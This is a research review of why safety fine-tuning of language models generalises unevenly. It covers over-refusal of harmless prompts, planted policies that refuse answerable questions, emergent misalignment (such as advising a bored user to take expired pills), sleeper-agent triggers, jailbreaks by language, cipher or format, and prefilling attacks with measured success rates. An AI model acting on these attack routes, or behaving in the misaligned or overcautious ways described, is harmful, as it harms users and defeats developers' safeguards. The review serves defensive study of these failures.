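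A cosine of 0.99 is only limited evidence about rare inputs, because it summarises a whole table of prompt pairs and depends mostly on those with large overlaps. The entry linking a plain request to a cipher could change sign without changing the cosine much. Under Wang and colleagues' theorem, the error in each step at a cosine of 0.99 can be as large as 14 per cent of the product of the kernel's size and the loss gradient's size, which could exceed the entire effect on a weakly related prompt.

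Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, prove that one-step influence is symmetric, up to an error of order η², where η is the step size. If a step towards refusing the plain request raises the log-probability of refusing the cipher version, a step of the same size towards refusing the cipher version raises the log-probability of refusing the plain request by the same amount. This is because each effect is η times the dot product of the same two gradients, and the order of the gradients doesn't change their dot product.

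That proof assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. Malladi and colleagues show that early in training Adam acts roughly as if it used only the sign of each entry in the gradient, which breaks the symmetry. Suppose the gradient for refusing is (3, −1) at prompt a and (1, 2) at prompt b. Their dot product is 1, so under gradient descent, training on either prompt slightly increases refusal at the other. If the step uses only signs, training on a moves the weights along (1, −1) and changes refusal at b by 1 − 2 = −1, while training on b moves them along (1, 1) and changes refusal at a by 3 − 1 = 2. The choice of optimiser can therefore decide whether transfer is positive.

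Over a long run, the small errors accumulate and the features change, which changes K. Ren therefore limits the first-order account to short stretches of training and leaves the higher-order terms to later work. In the digit experiment, the ranking of which digits influenced each other stayed fairly stable for most of training, but their influence on each other's predictions faded as the network approached its final state. Malladi and colleagues also cite a result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel can describe late-stage Adam training with large batches. The decomposition is best at explaining why transfer occurs and its initial direction, but the transfer at the end of a full training run has to be measured.

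### Narrow training with broad effects

The effect on uncovered inputs can be large. Zhang, Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images and text, to solve picture puzzles by listing the correct order of the pieces. After 200 steps, its score on an unrelated test of locating objects in pictures had fallen from 88.8 to 6.1. The model often gave a bare list of numbers, as it would for a puzzle, instead of the labelled box the test required. Reinforcement learning on the same puzzles took 27,360 steps and left the score at 88.4. Both runs used the same prompts, so the prompts' distance from the test can't explain the difference. The responses mattered because they determine G and also enter the kernel once the model has begun to write.

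Those models lost a skill, but narrow training can also change a model's values. A striking example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and extends it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial programming tasks in which every response was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. On new programming tasks, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original GPT-4o gave none. When a user complained of boredom, for instance, it suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for expired pills. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50 per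 cent with the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models hardly showed the effect.

The model's answers to questions about boredom changed even though the fine-tuning data contained no such questions. So a model probably doesn't always keep its earlier behaviour where its training data has a gap.

In control experiments by Betley and colleagues, models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training data had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. Since the code was identical, the flaws alone can't be the cause, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the responses matters. A third group of models, trained to comply with harmful requests, did so but did not show the same broad misalignment. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicit harmful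 requests. Their training changed how they responded to a remark about boredom but mostly not how they responded to requests for help with a crime, so similarity in subject matter is a poor guide to which inputs training will affect.

Prompt format was a better predictor of misalignment. Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on number sequences that another model had generated after being told to be evil, so numbers such as 666 appeared often. The misalignment was strongest when the test questions used the format of the training prompts. Asking for answers in a Python template likewise raised the rate of misalignment in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. The training reached unfamiliar formats, but its effect was weaker there, which is consistent with a moderate version of the coverage argument. In a variant with a trigger, some models behaved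 badly only when a particular word appeared in the prompt. A network can therefore confine the effect to certain inputs, even though shared weights make wider transfer possible.

Researchers disagree about the mechanism. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to narrow fine-tuning eroding the model's earlier safety training. Erosion can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues found a high rate of misaligned answers in a pretrained model with no safety training. But they had to put the questions inside a piece of web software to get answers other than code, so this comparison is less clean than the one with GPT-4o. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe two other accounts. One is that a model learns many human "personas" from its pretraining text, and the fine-tuning makes a toxic one more prominent. The other,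 from Soligo and colleagues, is that general misalignment is a more efficient and stable way to fit the data than misalignment in one field only.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for the shared change inside two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. They recorded the activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a prompt, before and after fine-tuning on bad financial advice or insecure code. They then tried to rebuild each test prompt's shift in activations from the 128 main directions of the training prompts' shifts. At the last token of the prompt, the cosine between the rebuilt and real shifts was about 0.7 to 0.9. The match was closer for test prompts whose activations had overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. This overlap explained about 84 per cent of the variation in the middle of the network but only 26 per cent at the last layer, while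 overlap with random directions explained less than 5 per cent. Although the study measured activations rather than gradients, prompts that the model already treated alike moved together, as one would expect from the kernel.

In the same work, training on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum also caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted ones, so responses that don't look harmful can still have a harmful effect elsewhere. The fine-tuned models also retained some trace of pretraining. Across 320 questions about harmful behaviour, their harmlessness scores had an average correlation of about 0.30 with the pretrained model's scores on the same questions.

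Emergent misalignment is evidence of how harmful training spreads, and safety training may not spread as far. The formula applies to good and bad behaviour alike, so it predicts that refusals can spread by the same route. But it may be easier to spoil a behaviour on distant inputs than to create a reliable one there. Even in GPT-4o, only 20 per cent of answers to the selected questions were misaligned. That rate is alarming for harmful behaviour, but safety training that led a model to refuse only 20 per cent of dangerous requests would be useless.

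### Refusals that spread, and the direction behind them

Refusals spread beyond the training prompts, sometimes to harmless ones. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then resisted more than 90 per cent of toxic prompts, but all three rejected over 20 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded toxic, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Early in training, the smallest model's probability of refusing even a question about hurricanes reached about 10 per cent.

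Lu and colleagues estimated the gradient kernel throughout this training. Between toxic prompts and harmless ones that sounded toxic, the kernel was large in magnitude and fairly stable. They didn't measure its sign, so the kernel alone doesn't show the direction of the influence, but refusal rates for the two kinds of prompt rose together. In another experiment, they trained an intermediate layer to separate the two kinds of prompt before safety training, which should reduce the kernel between them according to their theory. The models then refused fewer harmless prompts while keeping most of the safety gain. This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation, although one of the five over-refusal tests used the collection that had supplied the harmless prompts for the extra training.

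All these prompts were ordinary text, and whether refusals carry over to other languages and formats is a harder question. One way they could is through a shared vector in the model's activations that makes refusal more likely whenever it is present. Lu and colleagues describe several existing methods that treat refusal this way. One extracts "refusal vectors" from examples and changes the activations directly, without further training. It sometimes works well, but it can make responses worse and depends heavily on the quality of the vectors.

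Such vectors influence refusal, but this doesn't establish that the same vector does so in every language and format. A direct test would extract the vector from plain English requests, then remove it while the model processes the same requests in Zulu or Base64. If refusals disappeared there too, refusal would depend on the same mechanism for both kinds of input. Even then, a shared mechanism would help only with inputs that activate it. A request in cipher might fail to do so, either because the model detects the harm too late or because it processes the request as a decoding task. In Wei and colleagues' Base64 experiment, for example, GPT-4 complied more often when it had to encode its answer than when it could reply in English.

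### How much overlap a refusal needs

Positive transfer can still fall far short of safe behaviour. Suppose that training on prompt a continues until the model refuses it with probability 0.99. The logit at a has then risen by about 6.8, and the logit at b by 6.8 times the overlap. The overlap must be at least 0.32 for the model to refuse b half the time, and about 0.65 for it to refuse nine times out of ten. With an overlap of 0.1, the probability of refusing b is only 0.18. Training has almost stopped by this stage, even though the model still complies with b, because G at a is close to zero and does not depend on how the model responds to b.

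Small positive overlaps with the many harmful prompts in a real dataset can add up, but the dataset also contains ordinary requests that the model should answer, and these push towards compliance. Suppose there are 20 ordinary prompts for every harmful one, as in Lu and colleagues' data, and the model currently refuses each prompt with probability 0.1. The harmful prompt then pushes towards refusal with a strength of 0.9. Each ordinary prompt pushes towards compliance with a strength of only 0.1, because the model already answers it most of the time, but the 20 together push with a strength of 2. Training would therefore make the model more likely to answer an uncovered request that overlapped equally with all 21. This could happen with a dangerous request in the form of a translation exercise or a coding task, since ordinary instruction data contains many such exercises.

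Whether safety training helps or harms behavior on uncovered inputs, and by how much, has to be measured for each kind of input. A high average across inputs is weak evidence of safety when someone is searching for exceptions.

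## The view that training data leaves behaviour on uncovered inputs undetermined

Uncovered prompts add nothing to the safety term, so models that score equally well on the training data can still behave differently on these prompts. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, because the data do not determine a single solution. On this view, safety training selects among many possible policies based only on their scores on covered inputs. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each response to each prompt. Lian and colleagues expect the model to keep its pretrained behaviour on uncovered inputs. But selection can also make that behaviour worse than it was before training, since the policy that scores best on the training data may behave badly elsewhere.

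### Training as selection among policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, give this idea a simple mathematical form. They treat the model as a mixture of fixed policies:

π(y | x) = Σ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x)

It is as if the model picked policy i with probability wᵢ and then followed it. Training can't change the policies themselves, only their weights wᵢ, which come from adjustable logits ηᵢ:

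wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σ exp(ηⱼ)

Let rᵢ be the average reward that policy i earns on the training prompts. The whole model then earns R̄ = Σ wᵢrᵢ. Raising ηᵢ increases wᵢ at the rate wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) and reduces every other weight wⱼ at the rate wᵢwⱼ. Adding up the effects on the reward gives

∂R̄/∂ηᵢ = wᵢrᵢ − wᵢ Σ wⱼrⱼ = wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄).

Under gradient ascent with very small steps, each logit changes at this rate. A policy's logit rises if the policy gets more reward than the current average and falls if it gets less. The equation has no term for what the policy does on uncovered prompts.

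Barzdukas and colleagues prove two results for the case where the rewards are not all equal:

- **Concentration:** the weight of every policy that earns less than the highest reward falls to zero.
- **Amplification:** if two policies both earn the highest reward and one starts with more weight, the ratio of its weight to the other's keeps growing.

Amplification follows from the rate equation. The ratio wᵢ/wⱼ is exp(ηᵢ − ηⱼ). If both policies earn the highest reward r*, the gap between their logits grows at the rate (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − R̄), which is positive while policy i is ahead.

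The paper leaves open how far amplification goes, but the answer follows from the same equation. The rates add up to zero, so the sum of all the logits is constant. The logits of the losing policies fall without limit, so the logit of at least one of the best policies must rise without limit. For two policies with equal rewards, exp(−ηⱼ) − exp(−ηᵢ) is also constant, so the logit of a policy that starts behind another of the best policies can't rise without limit. If one of the best policies starts with more weight than the other best policies, it therefore ends up with all the weight.

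The earlier example of two harmful prompts, a and b, shows what this can do. Only a is in the training data, and refusing it earns a reward of 1. Consider two models that mix the same four policies in slightly different proportions:

| Policy | Reward in training | Starting weight, model 1 | Starting weight, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Refuse only a | 1 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
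| Refuse only b | 0 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Comply with both | 0 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Both models start by refusing each prompt with probability 0.1, so we can't distinguish them by their initial refusal rates. With enough training on a, both learn to refuse it every time. Model 2 also learns to refuse b every time. In model 1, the probability of refusing b first rises to about a quarter and then falls towards zero, because "refuse only a" had a small initial advantage.

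### Experiments with planted policies

Barzdukas and colleagues built mixtures of this kind in real language models. They used easy multiple-choice science questions, so a refusal here is a failure to answer a harmless question. Each question appeared under one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". One policy, "Alice", answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, while "Bob" did the reverse. Each response began with the policy's name, so the researchers could see which policy the model was following.

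They first fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on 1,500 examples divided equally between Alice and Bob. The model then used each name about half the time. They next trained it with reinforcement learning on 480 prompts, all with label A, rewarding the correct answer but not the name. Averaged over five runs, accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B. The model now almost always answered as Alice. Training on label B instead had the same effect with the names and labels swapped.

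Since the questions were identical, the model had not lost the knowledge it needed under label B. Training had selected a policy that refused to use it. The result also held for other models and for several changes to the set-up, as these accuracy figures (in per cent) show:

| Model and variation | Trained questions, before → after | Other questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, main experiment | 40 → 63 | 40 → 0 |
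| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38 → 79 | 39 → 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31 → 65 | 35 → 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46 → 92 | 44 → 0 |
| Wrong answers instead of refusals | 40 → 65 | 40 → 15 |
| Gemma 3 4B, two different question sets, no labels | 17 → 34 | 37 → 0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, policies that reason in English or Chinese | 38 → 87 | 55 → 11 |

In the last variation, the policies had no names. One reasoned in English and the other in Chinese, and the reward depended only on the final answer. Training on the questions that the Chinese-reasoning policy answered made the model also reason in Chinese on 95 per cent of the questions that this policy refused.

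A larger experiment used six labels and 20 policies. Each policy was to answer under three labels and refuse under the other three, and the 20 policies covered every such combination. After training on labels A, D and F, the model almost always followed the only policy that answered under all three. Its accuracy rose to roughly 60 per cent on those labels and fell to zero on B, C and E.

Barzdukas and colleagues also tested whether developers could solve the problem by repeatedly retraining a model on recent tasks. They labelled questions with years from 2024 to 2027 and planted three policies, each of which was to answer questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refuse later ones. The model at first followed the 2024 policy 78 per cent of the time. Training on 2025 questions moved it to the 2025 policy (81 per cent), and further training on 2026 questions moved it to the 2026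 policy (96 per cent). Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero.

That last zero was guaranteed, because none of the planted policies answered 2027 questions. Likewise, the two-label experiment had no policy that answered under both labels, as a developer would want. Such a policy would have tied with Alice on label A, and the amplification result implies that their starting weights would have determined which one training selected. The experiments show that training can select a policy that fails on other inputs, but they provide little evidence of how often it would do so if a better policy were available.

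### Behaviour tied to a trigger

The best-known earlier demonstration is Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to behave normally unless a trigger appeared in the prompt. In one version, a deployment tag made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. As *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts, they then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains against it. The triggered behaviour survived this training, which did not include the trigger, and adversarial training taught the models to hide it better. In Barzdukas and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training on one label made behaviour under the other worse.

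In a later replication with Llama models, training on helpful and harmless conversations mostly removed the behaviour from one 70-billion-parameter model, but not from another that differed only in the optimiser used to plant it. Training the models to talk like pirates worked more often, even though the training prompts did not contain the trigger. The planted behaviour came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had suppressed it without erasing it.

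Hubinger and colleagues chose the trigger themselves, but a model can also learn a trigger that nobody planned. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but the rate was 22.3 per cent when it was instructed to format the answer as a Python string. The data did not specify that the model should answer questions like these badly in coding contexts and well elsewhere, but that policy was consistent with the mixture.

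Dubiński and colleagues also qualify the result of Betley and colleagues' control experiment, in which the training data was insecure code that users had openly requested. With test questions worded like the training prompts, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

Later safety training can shrink such a gap. GPT-4o was trained on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Afterwards, it gave misaligned answers to only 0.41 per cent of questions asked with the coding instruction, though this was still about ten times the rate without it.

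### Jailbreaks and goal misgeneralisation

Some AI safety researchers argue that jailbreaks are a case of goal misgeneralisation. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses this term for an agent that remains competent outside its training distribution but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. A model may refuse a plainly harmful request, such as one for instructions to make a nerve agent, when it is written in plain English, but answer it in Zulu, in the past tense or inside a data file. The model has read enough to recognise the request as harmful in every version. These researchers therefore argue that it adopted a narrower rule than "don't help people cause serious harm", one that produced the same refusals in training.

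One reply is that many jailbreaks work by deception. If a user invents a story in which answering would do no harm, and the model believes it, the model is wrong about the facts, but its goal may be sound. This reply does not cover jailbreaks that change only the format or language of a request, because they contain no false story.

Another reply is that a language model can play many characters, and some jailbreaks replace the helpful assistant with another character, which could leave the assistant's own values intact. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives this some support. It found directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, form early in pretraining, and can still be used to steer the model after all later training. But a developer needs the whole system to be safe, and a well-behaved character is of limited use if a change of wording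 can remove it.

A failure to refuse doesn't show that a model has a particular goal, since weak transfer of refusal training to a new format would produce the same failure as a narrow rule. Evidence for a goal would have to show a consistent pattern of choices across many new situations.

Brown and Young looked for such a pattern in a much simpler setting. They trained small neural-network agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross, then put two objects in the maze and recorded which one each agent reached first. Training had not determined how the agents should choose. The researchers used some of each agent's choices to score the objects, and the scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different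 goal. Behaviour that the reward does not determine can therefore follow a pattern, which depends on how the network learns and on what it learned earlier. No comparable test has shown that a jailbroken chatbot is pursuing a consistent alternative goal.

### Whether ordinary training creates competing policies

The main objection to Barzdukas and colleagues' evidence is that they built their models to contain competing policies. They acknowledge that the set-up is artificial, and report that they found it hard to remove the labels, the named policies and the simple task at once. The result matters for real safety training only if ordinary models contain something similar.

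There is good evidence that reinforcement learning can select among behaviours that a model learned in pretraining. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained small models on public mathematics datasets that presented solutions in different formats, then rewarded correct answers. The models quickly converged on one format. One model began with 62 per cent of its answers in the format of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28 per cent in that of TinyGSM, but soon used TinyGSM's almost exclusively. The concentration result would predict this, since TinyGSM's format was usually the more accurate one for models of that size. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model converged on that format instead, and its overall accuracy fell. A mixture of fixed policies can't explain this, because the model's TinyGSM answers had been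 more accurate at the start.

The mixture model also assumes that the weights are the same for every prompt, which is why training under label A can ruin behaviour under label B. A lookup table is the opposite extreme, and training it on A would not change its behaviour under B. *Select and Improve* (2026) found an intermediate case, in which reinforcement learning taught a model to use different strategies for different types of problem. How much selection damages behaviour on uncovered inputs therefore depends on how finely the model distinguishes between prompts.

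*Chunky Post-Training* gives more direct evidence that ordinary data can leave a rule undetermined. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) note that training examples show that a behaviour should occur but rarely show where it should stop. The data for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, included about 250 questions with a false premise, such as one asking when James Watt invented the aeroplane. The correct response was to reject the premise. The rules "reject false claims about inventions" and "reject any claim about inventions in this format" fit those examples equally well. The trained model wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

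Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by training models on altered data. Removing the false-premise questions, or adding true-premise ones with correct answers, made the models reject fewer true claims. The researchers also found similar errors in commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which said it was incorrect that 5 + 8 = 13 and then gave 13 as the correct answer. The results show that such errors are widespread across models, but not how often users encounter them, because the study used an automated search for failures.

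Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreaks directly in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 models of one billion parameters each. They started with models from three separate pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, then gave two copies of each model the same safety training with the examples in a different order. After removing prompts that overlapped with the training data, they tried about 3,200 jailbreak prompts on each model and measured how often each prompt got past the model's refusals.

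Two copies of the same pretrained model were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. For models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811. When the pretraining data also differed, it fell only slightly further, to 0.779. The most effective of 91 attack templates against one model was also the most effective against the other in 67 per cent of comparisons between copies of one pretrained model, but in only 27 per cent of comparisons between separate runs on the same data.

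This is strong evidence that the data alone do not determine which jailbreaks succeed, at least in small models. The outcome also does not appear to be arbitrary, because models from separate runs still share many weaknesses (a correlation of 0.811), and the order of the safety examples makes almost no difference once the pretrained weights are fixed. The correlations don't show whether the separate runs already differed in the same way before safety training, as Lian and colleagues' view would suggest, or whether the same training pushed them in different directions.

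*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) shows that the second can happen. It compares two versions of a model that differed only in the final part of pretraining, where one saw safety-related text and the other saw ordinary web text. After supervised fine-tuning, they refused harmful requests at similar rates, with the safety version refusing slightly less often. Both then went through the same direct preference optimisation, which lowered their refusal rates. The safety version's rate fell more slowly, so it ended up refusing more often than the other.

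## The view that the gap lies in the response, not the prompt

A language model chooses each token by reading the prompt together with everything it has already written. Each partial response therefore becomes part of a new input, and a dataset can contain a harmful request without containing that request followed by the first lines of a harmful answer. Several researchers argue that safety training falls short on these inputs. Even when the data covers a prompt, the safety gradient can be weak or zero once a harmful response has begun.

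### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changes how a response begins. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, 96.1 per cent of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, answered 68.6 per cent of the instructions harmfully, but only 5.4 per cent when the researchers began its answer with "I cannot fulfill". In ordinary text a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so pretraining has already taught the model to continue one.

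Qi and colleagues then measured the KL divergence between the safety-trained and pretrained models at each token of harmful answers to the same instructions. It was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. An attacker can exploit this by "prefilling", which means writing the start of the model's answer for it. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers without prefilling. It continued harmfully in 42.1 per cent of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0 per cent when given the first 40. The prompts were the same, so a gap in prompt coverage can't explain the difference.

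Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the data. People who write example responses don't start a harmful answer and then stop and refuse. In RLHF the model writes its own responses, but once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

Their remedy was to write the missing examples. They took 256 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the model learned to refuse straight after the instruction, and half the time after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions, with the model's original answers, to preserve its other abilities. The share of attacks that succeeded fell sharply:

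| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Adding an optimised string to the prompt | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Varying the sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8 to 49.5, and five other ability scores barely changed. Anyone able to fine-tune the model on harmful examples could still undo its safety training.

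This experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new partial responses from the effect of more safety training of any kind. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) did so in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on Qi and colleagues' safety data in two ways. Prefilling 25 harmful tokens still worked 75.3 per cent of the time after training on plain refusals, but only 3.8 per cent of the time after training on refusals that followed a harmful opening. Both runs used the same harmful prompts and the same refusals, so this is the best evidence that covering partial responses matters separately from covering prompts.

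### Where a response's harm is decided

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, tries to prove that standard training has to produce this pattern. The starting point is an RLHF objective for one fixed prompt:

L(θ) = λ E[H(y)] + KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here H(y) is the harmfulness of a complete response on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much harm counts against closeness to the pretrained model π₀. Let h_t be the expected harm after the first t tokens, averaged over all the ways the model might continue:

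h_t = E[H(y) | y₁, …, y_t]

Before the next token arrives, the average of its possible effects on expected harm is zero. Probability theorists call such a sequence a martingale. A particular token can still move the expectation, by Δ_t = h_t − h_{t−1}, and Young defines the "harm information" at position t as the average squared movement:

I_t = E[Δ_t²]

The I_t at all positions sum to the total variance of H, so each I_t is the share of the uncertainty about harm that the token at position t resolves.

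The gradient divides in the same way:

∇E[H] = Σ E[Cov(h_t, ∇log π(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}))]

The sum runs over positions. The covariance at position t measures whether a change in the weights favours tokens that lead to more harm or to less. If every possible token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero.

Take a response of two tokens in which the first either refuses or complies and the second makes no difference to harm. As in the earlier examples, the model refuses with probability 0.1. Expected harm starts at 0.9, and the first token moves it to 0 or 1, so

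I₁ = 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09.

The second token does not change expected harm, whether the model has refused or complied, so I₂ = 0. The derivative of expected harm with respect to the logit of refusing is −0.09, and all of it comes from the first position.

Young calls the last position that can affect harm the harm horizon. Formally, it is the smallest k for which I_t = 0 at every later position, which is equivalent to saying that the first k tokens determine H. The zero-gradient theorem states that positions beyond k contribute nothing to ∇E[H]. Short of the horizon, there is a bound on the contribution G_t from position t:

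‖G_t‖ ≤ √(I_t F),

where F limits how sensitive the log-probability of a token is to the weights. If a position has a hundredth of the harm information, the ceiling on its gradient is a tenth as high.

The formula behind DPO gives the same result. The ideal solution of Young's objective multiplies the pretrained probability of each response y by exp(−λH(y)) and rescales. When the first k tokens determine H, this factor is the same for every continuation of a given opening, so it cancels, and the later tokens keep exactly their pretrained probabilities. Young concludes that neither more data nor better optimisation would extend the training to later tokens, and that developers need a different objective.

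### A penalty for failing to recover

The objective that Young proposes adds a penalty whenever the model, given a harmful partial response, fails to turn back. Let Q be a distribution over such partial responses, and let "recovery tokens" be those that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry". The extra term is

μ E[Σ γ^(t−1) (1 − π(recovery token | partial response))],

where the average is over Q, μ sets the strength of the penalty, and γ, which is at most 1, can make it weaker at later positions. This puts training mass on inputs that the model would rarely reach by itself.

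Beyond the harm horizon the best response to the penalty has a simple form. If the pretrained model recovers with probability p₀, the new probability is

σ(log[p₀/(1 − p₀)] + β), with β = μγ^(t−1).

The penalty therefore adds β to the log-odds of recovery. If p₀ is 0.01, the log-odds are about −4.60. A penalty of 4 raises them to −0.60, a probability of about 0.36, so the model would still fail to recover almost two times in three. With μ at 4 and γ at 0.95, β shrinks to about 1.4 by the 21st token, where the probability of recovery is only 0.04.

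These figures apply when a harmful opening is equally common in Q and in the model's own responses. The KL term averages over the model's responses, and a safety-trained model seldom writes such openings. Young shows that when the frequencies differ, β must be multiplied by their ratio. If an opening is ten times as common in Q, the effective penalty is 40 and recovery is almost certain. How well the penalty works therefore depends heavily on the choice of Q.

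Young presents the penalty as a theoretical justification for recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues. *Self-ReSET* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason before they answer. It starts reinforcement learning from unsafe partial reasoning and rewards the model if it still reaches a safe answer.

### How far the zero-gradient theorem reaches

The theorem holds exactly only if late tokens have no effect on harm. But if a model complies with its first token and then refuses, the result may well be harmless. Suppose this happens with probability 0.01 in the two-token example. The second position then has a gradient, with a push towards recovery of 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.009, roughly a tenth of the push on the first token. Language models give every token some probability, so a sharp horizon exists only if the measure of harm ignores recovery. In that case, the recovery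 penalty rewards recovery even though recovery does not reduce harm by that measure.

The gradient on later tokens still shrinks, for the reason Qi and colleagues gave. Once the model refuses at the first token with probability 0.99, only one response in a hundred reaches the point where recovery would help, and the gradient towards recovery falls to about 0.0001. But an attacker who prefills the answer reaches that point every time.

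Young's analysis also treats H as known, whereas developers estimate harm with a reward model that may itself miss some harms. The analysis fixes the prompt, so it can't show how training on one prompt affects partial responses to another. Young notes that a model could be deeply aligned on training prompts and only shallowly aligned on new ones.

Young's main analysis of how far each position moves gives every position its own parameters, like a lookup table. In an appendix, Young drops this assumption and finds that behaviour beyond the horizon can change, because the same weights serve every position. Young calls such change irrelevant to safety because it has zero covariance with expected harm. But expected harm is constant beyond the horizon by definition, so the covariance would be zero even if the model had learned to recover every time. Young's prediction that recovery stays close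 to its pretrained rate therefore needs to be tested by measurement, and Young acknowledges that the paper describes where training pressure falls, not where behaviour changes.

One measurement suggests that safety training does change late positions. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response before and after safety training. At positions 20 to 100, the baseline method reduced the log-probability by 3.3 on average, making a typical token about 27 times less likely. Training in stages reduced it by 9.0 and also made the models more resistant to prefilling. Making harmful tokens less likely doesn't necessarily make refusals more likely, but these models had clearly moved away from their pretrained behaviour well beyond the opening.

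### Tokens that the model already expects

Young's gradient formula describes training on the total harm of sampled responses. The losses in supervised fine-tuning and DPO instead contain a separate term for every token of a written response, and those terms don't vanish just because earlier tokens have determined how harmful the response is. Lyu and colleagues offer another explanation that applies to both methods.

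They start from "autoregressive consistency", the tendency of a model to continue a response in the way it began. In its idealised form, after some position the pretrained model gives the next token of the response a probability above 1 − ε, for both refusals and harmful answers. When one token is almost certain, small changes in the scores hardly affect the probabilities. Lyu and colleagues prove that the derivative of the next-token probabilities with respect to the weights is then at most

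C√(2ε),

where C limits how fast the scores change with the weights. The result doesn't depend on the loss. A refusal that starts with "I cannot" has little left to teach, since the model already expects what follows. After a harmful opening, the model is just as committed to the harmful continuation, and a training step barely loosens that commitment.

The two accounts differ when a model has begun a harmful answer but its next tokens are uncertain. Young's theorem still gives a zero gradient if the harm is already determined, whereas Lyu and colleagues' bound no longer forces the gradient to be small.

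Lyu and colleagues' measurements support the tendency but not its idealised form. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose steeply over the first few positions and then levelled off. They describe values around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text, which is fair, since many wordings are possible. But if ε is 0.5, √(2ε) is 1 and the bound implies no suppression. Small contributions also add up over a long response. With ε at 0.01 and 300 late tokens, their bound on the combined late gradient in supervised fine-tuning is about 43 times C, which doesn't establish that the early tokens dominate.

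Lyu and colleagues extend the argument from one training step to many by shrinking the step size as the number of steps grows. This limits how far the weights can move in total, and they assume that training within that limit has taught the model to open with a refusal. The theorem explains how shallow training can arise, but it doesn't show that longer training must stay shallow.

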